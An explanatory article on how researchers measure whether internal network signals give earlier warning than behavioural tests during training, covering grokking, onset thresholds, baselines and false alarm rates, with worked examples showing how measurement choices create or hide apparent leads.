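# Fair comparison of lead time between internal and behavioural signals during model training

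## Internal signals, behavioural signals and lead time

Researchers can track a neural network during training by testing its behaviour or by measuring something inside it. Many papers report that the internal measurement changes first, and the number of training steps between the two changes is the lead time. A reliable lead would be useful because a developer could learn that a model is about to acquire a dangerous skill before behavioural tests show any sign of it. Whether a reported lead is real depends a good deal on how the researchers measured each change.

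### What researchers measure during training

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, that turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the training program runs some examples through the network and computes the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which shows which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. A checkpoint is a saved or measured state of the network at one training step.

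A network can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Researchers therefore keep some examples back and report held-out accuracy (also called test or validation accuracy), the share of these unseen examples that the network gets right. Held-out accuracy is a behavioural signal, meaning a number that depends only on the model's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to possible answers.

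An internal signal is a number that researchers compute from the weights, the gradients or the activations, which are the intermediate values between input and output. A simple example is the total size of the weights. Other signals need a probe, a small classifier or formula that reads a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, warns that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and that the network may never use it.

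Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of signal to study language models in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Further training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave dangerously on unrelated questions. For the internal signal, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every 10 training steps and measured how far its average activations had moved along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. For the behavioural signal, they had another model, GPT-4o, grade the answers, and they labelled a checkpoint dangerous once more than 6% of the graded answers were misaligned.

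### Grokking and hidden progress

Much of the work on lead time uses a small, artificial problem called modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. With 113 numbers instead of 12, there are 12,769 possible sums, which fill a square table. Researchers train the network on some of the cells and test it on the rest.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of this kind. When they trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level, and it barely moved for the first 100,000. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking. The long plateau raises the question of whether anything useful happens inside the network while held-out accuracy stays flat.

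Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, answered this question for a different task, sparse parity. The input is a string of plus and minus ones, and the correct answer is the product of a few of them, at positions the network has to find. Guessing some of the positions correctly gives no more accuracy than guessing none, so accuracy stays near chance and then jumps. Barak and colleagues showed that training makes steady progress before the jump, rather than searching blindly until it gets lucky. The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat. In their account, each relevant weight drifts in a consistent direction under a good deal of noise. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the noise only in proportion to its square root, so the drift eventually exceeds the noise.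 The loss improves visibly only once the relevant weights have outgrown all the others. For an idealised network, they also proved that, as the inputs get longer, training spends nearly all of its time before success with an error rate of at least 49%.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 30% of the addition table. The network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, using five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues derived two measures from this. Restricted loss is the loss when only those five frequencies are kept in the network's output scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

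Training fell into three phases. The network memorised its examples until epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only in the third phase, cleanup, which lasted until about epoch 14,000. Each epoch was a single training step in this experiment, so the new mechanism was forming for about 8,000 steps before test loss dropped. Another internal measure, of how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, rose sharply only during cleanup, as test loss dropped.

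These results showed that a model can make real progress while its accuracy stays flat, but they did not provide advance warning of the transition. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network and wrote that they could not predict when the transition would come.

### Onset, alarm rule and lead

To get from two curves to a lead time, a researcher has to reduce each curve to one step number. The onset is the training step at which a signal first meets a stated criterion for having changed. An alarm rule is the complete recipe that produces the onset: the measure, the baseline from which the researcher judges a change, the threshold and any smoothing. "Fire when the probe score has stayed 0.2 above its starting level for three checkpoints in a row" is an alarm rule. "When the probe score takes off" is not. The lead time is then

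lead time = behavioural onset − internal onset,

which is positive when the internal signal changes first. An internal onset at step 4,000 and a behavioural onset at step 5,000 give a lead of 1,000 steps. The behavioural signal and alarm rule on the other side of the subtraction are the behavioural comparator, and a slow comparator lengthens the lead just as well as a fast internal signal does.

Even the bookkeeping can tilt the result. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, scores an alarm that comes after the event as a lead of zero, whereas Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, keeps the negative number. Two runs with leads of +300 and −300 steps average zero under Sivasankar's convention and +150 under Howe's. (Howe mostly reports medians, which suffer less from this.)

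An alarm rule can fail in two ways. A miss is a run in which the change happens but the rule does not fire before it. A false alarm is an alarm in a negative run, where the change never happens. The false alarm rate is the share of negative runs in which the rule fires. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) reports both kinds of problem in networks that learn from unlabelled data and sometimes get worse as training goes on. Even the best combinations of signal and alarm rule, picked after the fact, fired within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines, and they also fired in some runs without a decline.

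### Order, detection and forecast

The sentence "the internal signal led by 1,000 steps" can mean any of three things. The claim about order is that the internal change happened first. The claim about detection is that someone watching the internal signal could have known earlier than someone watching behaviour, given the same resources and false alarm rate. The most ambitious claim is a forecast, that someone watching the internal signal can predict when the behaviour will change.

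The order in which signals appear is the easiest thing to show and the least informative. Sivasankar trained 180 small networks on arithmetic and related tasks, and 179 of them grokked. All 179 memorised their training examples before they generalised, and memorisation led by a wider average margin than the internal measure under study. Anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking. Barak and colleagues make a similar concession about progress measures in general, noting that if a program works through a fixed list of guesses, its step counter counts as a progress measure.

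An experiment by Howe has order without detection. The capability was induction, which is continuing a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it last time, and the internal signal was an earlier part of the same mechanism, a component that attends to the previous token (roughly, the previous word). Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token pays off whether or not anything repeats. In ten runs that learned induction, the component was in place at least 1,525 steps ahead. But it also formed in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible to learn. The order was right every time and the false alarm rate was 100%, so the alarm could not distinguish a run that was about to change from one that never would. (Howe repaired the rule by requiring an early behavioural sign at the same checkpoint, which removed the false alarms.)

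More often the evidence for detection is missing. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), an internal signal separates a disturbed training run from a healthy one about 8 epochs before accuracy does. The paper adds that the thresholds were chosen afterwards, with one run per condition, and that the 8-epoch gap is not yet a detection time.

An internal signal can also identify which runs will grok without predicting when. For example, an alarm might fire in every run that will grok and in no other, well before any comparable behavioural rule could, yet grokking might follow after 500 steps in one run and 20,000 in the next. Sivasankar's timing data show a similarly loose relationship. Across tasks, the step at which the internal structure appeared had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the step at which the network grokked (1 would be perfect agreement in order, 0 none). In eight of nine tasks, the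 gap between the two steps varied more from run to run than the grokking step did, so adding the average gap to the internal onset would give a worse prediction than guessing the average grokking step. The data include only one run that failed to grok, which is too few to settle the detection claim either way.

A signal can be accurate without giving much lead time. In Howe's main experiment, an alarm rule on the ordinary training loss ranked 30 runs by the timing of induction exactly as well as the internal signal did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both, but the median lead was 50 steps for the loss and 975 for the internal signal. The monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues separates dangerous from safe checkpoints almost perfectly, scoring 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but this score does not show that it gives a lead. The monitor also fired at or before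 the behavioural crossing in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, but that figure does not establish a lead either, because it counts ties as successes.

Most published leads are evidence of little more than the order in which the signals changed. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the demonstrations are retrospective, with researchers studying the finished mechanism, deriving a measure from it and then applying that measure to earlier saved checkpoints.

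### An imaginary run with no lead

With real networks nobody knows the true lead, which makes it hard to see what a measurement has added to it. An imaginary run avoids the problem. Let one hidden quantity, the strength of some new ability, rise with the training step t as

s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 5000)/250)).

This S-shaped curve starts near 0, passes one half at step 5,000 and levels off near 1. Solving for t shows that the ability reaches any level s at step t = 5000 + 250 ln(s/(1 − s)).

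| Level of s | Training step |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,851 |
| 0.10 | 4,451 |
| 0.50 | 5,000 |
| 0.90 | 5,549 |
| 0.99 | 6,149 |

The internal signal and the behavioural signal at each step depend only on the value of s(t) at that step, so the true lead is zero. If both signals equal s(t), and a researcher measures them at every step without noise and applies the same threshold to each, the measured lead is also zero. The following sections keep the same network and show how changing only the measurement can produce a measured lead.

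The same choices can also hide a real lead. If behaviour trails the internal signal by 400 steps, so that it depends on s(t − 400), equal thresholds recover the 400-step lead. But a researcher who uses a threshold of 0.9 for the internal signal and 0.1 for behaviour records onsets at steps 5,549 and 4,851, and wrongly concludes that behaviour changed first by about 700 steps.

Evidence suggests that some leads of this sort are real. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. They could make it draw these by intervening on its internal representations, well earlier in training than an ordinary request could.

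Sivasankar's experiments show that the choice of measurement can easily hide such a lead. The internal measure counts how many units in a network agree on one frequency, and its value depends on the order in which the researcher lists the possible answers. For multiplication modulo 97, listing them as successive powers of a single number suits the task, because multiplication then becomes addition of exponents. With this order, the measure crossed its threshold before grokking in all 20 networks, by 1,745 steps on average. With random orders, the same activations crossed the threshold in 17 networks, never before grokking and on average 1,029 steps after it. Part of the difference comes from using the same threshold for both, since untrained networks already score higher with the suitable order. When both had to show an equal rise instead, the suitable order still came first in at least 16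 of the 20 networks.

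## Thresholds and baselines that set the onset times

The imaginary run showed no lead as long as its researcher used the same threshold for both signals. Researchers who study real networks often use very different thresholds for the two. They date the internal change to the step at which the signal has risen some way above its starting level, but the behavioural change to the step at which accuracy is nearly perfect. Part of the lead they report is then the time the network took to finish learning.

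### Common onset criteria

An onset criterion can be an absolute level, such as 98% accuracy. This works well for accuracy because it always runs from 0 to 100%, but most internal signals have no natural scale. Researchers therefore tend to define an internal change relative to the signal's values in the same run. Some wait for a multiple of the baseline, such as ten times the starting level. Others use a fraction of the final range, such as the halfway point between the signal's lowest and highest values. Another option is to measure the rise in multiples of the signal's standard deviation during a quiet period.

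With any of these, the researcher must also decide whether to count the first crossing or only a sustained one, where the signal stays past the threshold for several evaluations in a row. This choice can move the onset by thousands of steps if the curve is jagged, but it hardly matters if the curve is smooth.

The table applies several criteria to the same curve, the ability s(t) from the imaginary run.

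| Criterion | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the starting level | 576 |
| Three noise units above the baseline, if one unit is 0.01 | 4,131 |
| Ten times the starting level, with a constant background of 0.01 added to the signal | 4,422 |
| Absolute level of 0.1 | 4,451 |
| Half of the final range | 5,000 |
| Absolute level of 0.98 | 5,973 |

The arithmetic in the first row is right, although the result looks absurd. Long before step 5,000, s(t) is tiny and grows tenfold every 250 × ln 10 = 576 steps. A rule with a threshold of ten times the starting level therefore fires at step 576, when the ability is still about 0.00000002. If the transition came at step 50,000 instead of 5,000, the rule would still fire at step 576.

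Real signals usually have some background level, which makes the rule less erratic but still just as arbitrary. A background of 0.01 moves the onset to step 4,422. With a background of 0.2, the rule never detects an onset, because the signal would have to reach 2.0 but levels off at 1.2.

Thresholds set in noise units have a similar weakness, because a less noisy signal crosses them earlier. If one noise unit is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the onset moves from step 4,131 to step 3,548. A rise that stands out from the noise may also carry no information about timing. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) describes a training method that uses an alarm set in noise units to decide when to strengthen weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In small networks learning addition modulo 97, the time of the internal signal's peak did not correlate with the time of grokking.

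### How unequal thresholds create a lead

The size of the artificial lead follows from the formula for the imaginary run. The ability reaches a level a at step 5000 + 250 × logit(a), where logit(a) is short for ln(a/(1 − a)). If the internal alarm fires at level a and the behavioural onset is at level b, then

lead = 250 × [logit(b) − logit(a)].

For a = 0.1 and b = 0.98, this gives a lead of 250 × (3.892 + 2.197), or about 1,520 steps, even though both signals are the same curve. Lowering the behavioural threshold b to 0.5 cuts the lead to 549 steps.

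The formula for the lead does not include the midpoint of the transition, step 5,000. It does include the 250, which sets how long the transition takes. If training were ten times slower, the same two thresholds would produce a lead of about 15,200 steps. A longer lead is therefore no more impressive if it is longer only because training was slower.

If behaviour actually trails the internal signal by D steps, the measured lead is D plus the same expression. With the two thresholds swapped, the expression equals −1,522 steps, so a true lead of 1,500 steps would be measured as −22 steps.

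Equal thresholds remove the artefact only if the two signals follow the same curve, and accuracy often follows a different one because it has a built-in threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question. Its accuracy can stay at zero if one wrong answer always remains slightly more likely. Suppose that s(t) is the probability of the correct answer on every question, and that there is only one wrong answer. Accuracy then jumps from 0 to 100% at step 5,000, and applying a threshold of 0.1 to both signals still gives a lead of 549 steps.

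It is therefore safer to compare quantities of the same kind. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) did this by comparing when two losses began to fall: ordinary test loss and restricted loss, one of the measures that Nanda and colleagues introduced. Their network learned to decide whether two numbers have the same parity, a task in which generalisation can take more than 8,000 epochs. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. The task may partly explain this small gap, since Nanda and colleagues also compared losses and found a gap of thousands of steps for modular addition.

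### One signal, several leads

Real data show the same dependence on the threshold. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tracked the probabilities that networks gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples of modular addition. They fitted a simple linear model to the movement of these probabilities over short windows of training and used the size of the misfit as their signal. This signal depends only on outputs, so it is behavioural by the definitions used here, but the same point about thresholds applies. The alarm fired when the misfit exceeded some multiple of the run's own baseline, and a run counted as grokking when it reached 99% test accuracy. They tested the alarm on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

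| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in advance | Alarms in the other runs | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

The rule with the longest lead fires in nearly every run. Wang and colleagues chose the middle rule in advance as a rough heuristic, and they report a 95% interval of 142 to 2,426 steps for its lead. In another set of 16 runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), five runs grokked, but the same rule never fired. A threshold set at a given multiple of the baseline may suit one batch of runs and be useless for the next, even with the same network and task.

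### Curvature and sustained accuracy

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports some of the longest leads in this literature. The internal signal is the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training updates matters. Starting from the current weights, Xu updates the network on one small batch of examples, A, and then on another, B. Xu then goes back to the same starting weights and repeats the updates in the opposite order. The defect is

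D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of weights that result, ηg_A and ηg_B are the updates that each batch would produce from the starting point, and the double bars denote length. If the gradients were the same everywhere nearby, the order would make no difference and D would be zero. A large D means that the gradients change over short distances, or in geometric terms that the loss surface is curved.

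Curvature onset is the first step at which the median of five such measurements exceeds both ten times its baseline and an absolute floor of 20. The baseline is the median of the first three measurements in the run, and the floor prevents an alarm when that baseline is close to zero. The criterion for grokking is stricter, because test accuracy must be at least 0.98 at three evaluations in a row, while curvature has to cross a low threshold only once.

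Xu applied these rules to two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings of brackets outputs how deeply nested each position in a string is. For each task, Xu varied the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates.

One Dyck run shows how much the measured lead depends on the onset criteria. With a learning rate of 0.01 and seed 42, curvature onset came at step 900 and sustained grokking at step 11,900, a lead of 11,000 steps. But accuracy also first crossed 0.98 at step 900, so the lead is zero if a first crossing is enough for both signals.

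Xu discusses this run and defends the sustained criterion. At this learning rate, accuracy swung across the 0.98 line more than 80 times in each of the three runs, so the network repeatedly reached the solution and lost it. Xu therefore does not count a single good evaluation as grokking, because doing so would make the run appear to grok 13 times faster than it did.

Sustained accuracy is a reasonable definition of the event, but it does not determine which signal gave the earlier warning, because the behavioural alarm can use a different criterion. If the event is sustained accuracy at step 11,900, both curvature and the first accuracy above 0.98 would have given an alarm 11,000 steps ahead, so curvature had no advantage in this run.

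The instability at high learning rates makes this an extreme case, but the criteria also matter in more stable runs. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu dates grokking in six of the runs to when accuracy first reaches 0.95, while the curvature onsets stay the same.

| Task and seed | Curvature onset (step) | Lead to sustained accuracy of 0.98 | Lead to first accuracy of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 2,700 | 400 |
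| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 4,200 | 1,200 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 7,300 | 800 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 5,800 | 2,300 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 5,300 | 2,300 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 6,200 | 1,500 |

The average lead falls from about 4,700 steps to 800 in the Dyck runs, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 in the SCAN runs. All six leads remain positive, so the order of events stays the same. But 0.95 is still a high threshold for behaviour, and the comparison does not show how much of the lead would remain if the threshold were low enough to mark when accuracy starts to rise.

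### Runs in which the curvature alarm fails

The curvature rule can also miss grokking. Xu's summary gives a positive lead in 11 of 11 SCAN runs, but 12 runs grokked. The other run, with a learning rate of 0.001 and seed 2024, grokked at step 2,500 without a curvature onset.

The absolute floor may be part of the reason. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) had introduced the same rule in experiments on modular arithmetic. The largest defect in a run reached about 10,000 at low learning rates but only 20 to 60 at high ones, close to the floor of 20. The experiments comprised 72 runs, covering four operations, six learning rates and three seeds. All four operations grokked at every rate, but only 43 of the runs with a detectable onset entered the lead-time analysis.

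The arithmetic experiments also included two operations that the networks never learned to generalise. Their curvature still grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, well past the threshold of ten times. In the operations that grokked, it grew at least 513-fold, so a threshold of 100 times baseline would have separated the two groups. That threshold would have been crossed later, though, and Xu does not report how much lead would have remained. Xu notes that the groups can be distinguished only in retrospect, because their curves overlap early in training, when a warning would be useful. This study also used a lower accuracy threshold, the first step to reach 90%, and the lead at a learning rate of 0.001 was 600 to 1,600 steps.

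The later paper reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the six grokked. The curvature alarm may still have triggered in some of them.

### Why the lead seems to grow faster than training time

Xu also found that the lead grows more than proportionally with the time a network takes to grok. Fitting the lead as a power of the grokking step gave exponents of 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. Xu takes the exponents above 1 as a sign that the warning improves in slow training runs, where it is most valuable, and reports warning windows of 95 to 97% of training at the lowest learning rates.

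An exponent above 1 requires much less than that. Let T be the grokking step and O the curvature onset, so that the lead is T − O. Suppose that O grows in proportion to T to the power β, and write f for the fraction O/T. The exponent is the percentage change in the lead for each 1% change in T, which works out as

exponent = (1 − βf) / (1 − f).

This exponent is greater than 1 whenever β is less than 1, that is, whenever the onset grows less than proportionally with the grokking step. This includes the case where the onset does not change at all.

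That is close to what happened in SCAN. Across the 11 runs, the grokking step ranged from 1,700 to 115,000, a factor of 68, but the curvature onset ranged only from 700 to 3,000. If we replace every measured onset with step 1,000 and refit the same 11 runs, the exponent is 1.21 and the line explains 98.5% of the variation. This is nearly as good a fit as the measured onsets give, with an exponent of 1.18 and 99.0% of the variation explained.

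The Dyck exponent is also less certain than the others. An earlier fit with three learning rates gave 0.91. The fit with six gave 1.13 with a standard error of 0.10, which is consistent with an exponent of 1.

The power law also cannot predict how long after an alarm a run will grok, because it calculates the lead from the grokking step, which is still unknown when the alarm fires. Three SCAN runs with curvature onset at step 1,000 grokked at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. These runs had different learning rates, but the wait also varies between runs with the same learning rate. At a rate of 0.0005, two runs with onset at step 1,500 grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000.

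### What the interventions add

Xu also tested whether interfering with training changes when a network groks. Xu first recorded the 16 main directions in which the weights moved during an ordinary run on modular arithmetic, then weakened the part of each update outside those directions in new runs. When that part was removed completely, none of 12 runs grokked. This result alone proves little, because limiting about 290,000 weights to 16 directions severely restricts training, and using 16 random directions also prevented grokking. Partial removal is more informative. Removing three quarters of the movement outside the recorded directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps for all four operations, while doing the same with random directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps.

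Pushing the weights in the direction that the defect picks out did not change when the runs grokked. Xu tried pushes of up to 500 times the size of a normal update, and all 27 runs still grokked at around step 3,200.

The results differed on the other tasks. On Dyck, a single large push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, and restricting the updates delayed it to about step 4,500. On SCAN, the large push prevented grokking within the training budget, while repeated small doses of noise brought it forward to about step 8,500. Ordinary runs took 9,500 to 17,500 steps, so this is about 11% faster than the fastest of them, although Xu describes it as 32% faster.

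These experiments are evidence that movement in particular directions affects when a network groks, which a correlation in time could not show. They do not establish that curvature gives early warning, because a process can help cause grokking and still become visible no sooner than the first rise in accuracy. The interventions also leave the onset criteria unchanged, so they cannot show how much of an 11,000-step lead comes from comparing a first crossing with a sustained one.

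### A class-separation ratio with a late baseline

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes an internal signal computed from the network's last activations before its output on a set of held-out examples, grouped by correct answer. The signal is the average squared distance between the centres of different groups, divided by the average squared distance of examples from the centre of their own group. It rises as the groups become tighter and further apart.

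The flag fires when this ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose the factor by trying several values on one seed, then kept it for all the experiments. The onset of grokking is the first evaluation with held-out accuracy above 95%. For multiplication modulo 97, the flag fired before grokking on all eight seeds, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250).

Golwala's own early-stopping experiment casts doubt on the paper's claim that the flag fires before the transition is visible in held-out accuracy. To test whether training could end soon after the flag, Golwala recorded held-out accuracy 200 steps after it in five further runs. Guessing would give about 1% accuracy.

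| Seed | Flag (step) | Accuracy 200 steps after the flag | First accuracy above 95% (step) | Lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 35.2% | 4,800 | 800 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 31.6% | 5,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 36.5% | 5,100 | 700 |
| 42 | 3,900 | 7.1% | 5,900 | 2,000 |
| 123 | 3,500 | 99.3% | 3,700 | 200 |

Within 200 steps after the flag, accuracy was well above chance in every run and had passed 30% in four of the five. A behavioural alarm set at 5% accuracy would have fired by then. The average lead would shrink from 980 steps to at most 200, and it could be zero or negative, since the table does not give accuracy at the flag. A 5% alarm might fire too early in some runs, and checking this would require accuracy from before the flag. Still, most of the reported lead is the time accuracy took to reach 95% after it had visibly begun to rise.

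The baseline also prevents the flag from firing before step 3,000, however early the clusters form. When Golwala trained on 40% or 50% of the examples, the networks grokked at around step 3,000, and the lead was −500 steps in one run and zero in the other. Golwala attributes this to clustering and generalisation happening almost together when data are plentiful. That may be right, but these runs cannot show it, because the rule takes its baseline in the middle of the transition.

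In the imaginary run, the choice of baseline step can strongly affect the result. An alarm set at 2.5 times the level at step 3,000 fires at step 3,229. With the baseline at step 4,000 instead, it fires at step 4,236. The ability is the same in both cases, but the alarm fires about 230 steps after whichever baseline the researcher chose.

Slow runs have the opposite problem, because they leave a lot of time after step 3,000 for something to cross a threshold. Golwala's longest lead is 14,800 steps, in a network that learned to compose permutations of five objects and grokked at step 20,200. In the same run, the total size of the weights led by 12,600 steps, although Golwala dismisses it as a lagging signal because it changed about 450 steps after grokking in the eight-seed experiment. Both experiments used the same alarm rule.

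Like Xu, Golwala tested interventions. Multiplying the learning rate by five when the flag fired moved the average grokking step from 5,567 to 4,900, and cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it to 16,267. Golwala reads this as a hint that the flag tracks a condition for generalisation, but did not compare the results with the same changes made at other times. Wang and colleagues made that comparison for their own alarm, halving the learning rate when it fired, at a fixed step or at a random step. Halving it at the alarm gave no reliable speed-up over the other two schedules and prevented grokking in 10% of runs.

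Lin and Wang varied the timing much more thoroughly. They briefly raised or lowered weight decay, then restored it, and repeated this from thousands of starting points in 70 runs. Early in the plateau, the effects on the grokking time followed no clear order. Later, but while accuracy was still at chance, stronger weight decay consistently made grokking happen earlier and weaker weight decay delayed it. Sensitivity to weight decay is therefore not unique to the moment when an alarm fires. Their design also avoids much of the threshold problem, because they compare the disturbed and undisturbed runs at the same accuracy. Their results are evidence of a real change inside the network before accuracy moves, but the method can't serve as an alarm because finding that change took more than 200,000 extra training branches.

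### Why fractions of the maximum fail

A fraction-of-maximum rule seems to solve these problems. It sets each signal's onset at the step where that signal reaches half of its own highest value, so neither an arbitrary scale nor an early baseline can favour one signal. In the imaginary run, both onsets fall at step 5,000, which gives the correct lead of zero.

Brain researchers use similar rules to time electrical responses. *ERPLAB*, a software toolbox for analysing brain recordings, finds the peak of a response and works backwards to the point where the voltage was a given fraction of the peak, such as half. Its documentation describes the method as accurate and robust. *Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures*, a guide to these methods, advises that a threshold of 10% of the peak is closer to the true onset but more vulnerable to noise, so 30% is often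 the better choice. In both cases the researcher has the complete response before looking for its onset.

A rule that places onset where a signal first reaches half of its maximum over the run cannot be applied reliably during training, because the highest value so far may not be the highest value of the run. The rule also has a serious flaw when applied after the run has ended. Every run reaches half of its own maximum, so a network that never learns the task still gets an onset, determined by whichever small fluctuation happened to be largest.

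A single faulty measurement can also change the maximum. Suppose the behavioural signal in the imaginary run has one faulty reading of 1.9 late in training. Half of the maximum is now 0.95, and the behavioural onset moves from step 5,000 to step 5,736. If the faulty reading is instead 2.5 and comes at step 20,000, the signal reaches half of its maximum only at that reading. The internal onset is still at step 5,000, so the measured lead becomes 15,000 steps.

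Howe twice had trouble with a rule that dated the event to the point where a measure reached 50% of its maximum in each run. The rule failed first in experiments on grokking, then on Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints, where an outlier late in training distorted the onset in one series of checkpoints. Using the final value instead of the maximum would not have been safe either. In the smallest Pythia model, the score for induction (the ability to continue a repeated sequence) fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training, so the halfway mark would depend on which checkpoint the researcher measured last.

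Howe replaced the rule with absolute criteria. The new behavioural measure was how much better a model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears, and the onset required an advantage of at least 2 nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). In Howe's own training runs, the advantage had to last for two evaluations in a row. Absolute thresholds can still be unequal, but in the Pythia models any behavioural threshold between 0.022 and 9.7 nats gives the same onset. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training text, the advantage was 0.022 nats, while the internal precursor of induction had already reached roughly ten times its baseline. At the next checkpoint examined, the advantage was 9.7 nats.

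## False alarms, missed changes and runs where nothing happens

Lowering an alarm's threshold makes it fire earlier, and a comparison based only on lead time includes no penalty for firing too early. A rule that fires at step 1 of every run, regardless of the network's state, would therefore have the longest possible lead. On the division task in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking, this rule would have given nearly a million steps of warning. It is useless because it would also fire in every run that never groks, but this flaw can't be detected in a study that contains only grokking runs.

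### Leads at equal false alarm rates

In the imaginary run, an internal threshold of 0.1 and a behavioural threshold of 0.98 gave a lead of about 1,520 steps, although both signals followed the same curve. Suppose the researcher also has ten negative runs, in which both signals rise a little and then stop. The internal signal peaks at 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. The behavioural signal stays lower, peaking at 0.01 in three runs, 0.02 in two, 0.03 in two, and 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 in the other three. The internal threshold of 0.1 produces false alarms in six of the ten runs.

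For a fairer comparison, the researcher chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, sets each signal's threshold as low as that rate allows, and measures both lead times to the same event. In the table, the event is behaviour reaching 0.98, and the lead times are rounded to ten steps.

| False alarms allowed | Internal threshold | Internal lead | Behavioural threshold | Behavioural lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
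| 0 of 10 | 0.40 | 1,070 | 0.06 | 1,660 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.25 | 1,250 | 0.04 | 1,770 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.12 | 1,470 | 0.02 | 1,950 |

The behavioural alarm now gives about 500 steps more warning than the internal one at every false-alarm rate, because the behavioural signal is less noisy in the runs where nothing happens. If the internal signal were the less noisy one in those runs, the internal alarm would give more warning. The positive runs are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which signal gives the better warning.

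For each threshold, the researcher applies the rule to all the runs and plots the typical lead in the positive runs against the false alarm rate, which is the share of negative runs in which the rule fires. This gives a curve for each signal, and the better signal has the higher curve at false alarm rates that a user could accept. The rule that fires at step 1 has a false alarm rate of 100%, so it appears at the far right of the plot. The negative runs have to last as long as the positive ones, because a noisy signal has more chances to cross a threshold in a longer run.

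A missed change has no lead time, so it easily drops out of the average. Suppose an alarm leads by 200, 400 and 3,000 steps in three runs, an average of 1,200. A stricter threshold that misses the first two changes and catches the third 2,500 steps early raises the average to 2,500, although it is worse in every run. Published averages often leave out misses. Xu's lead times omit the SCAN run that grokked without a curvature alarm, and one of Sivasankar's averages, a lag of 1,143 steps, covers only 7 of 20 networks because the signal never held its threshold in the other 13. Counting each miss as a lead of zero prevents a stricter threshold from gaining in this way, and the share of changes caught should appear next to the lead.

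In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the chosen alarm had a median lead of 1,068 steps and caught 4 of 5 grokking runs, but it also fired in 6 of the 12 others. A rule that tosses a coin at step 1 and fires on heads would have the same expected false alarm rate, 50%. Similar networks grokked after about 3,400 steps on average, so when the coin came up heads, its lead would be about three times as long as the real alarm's. The real alarm's only advantage is that it caught four of the five grokking runs, and a coin would catch at least four 19% of the time, so at this threshold the alarm has not clearly beaten chance. The underlying signal may still be informative, since it scored 0.93 (0.5 is chance) for separating grokking runs from the others across all thresholds.

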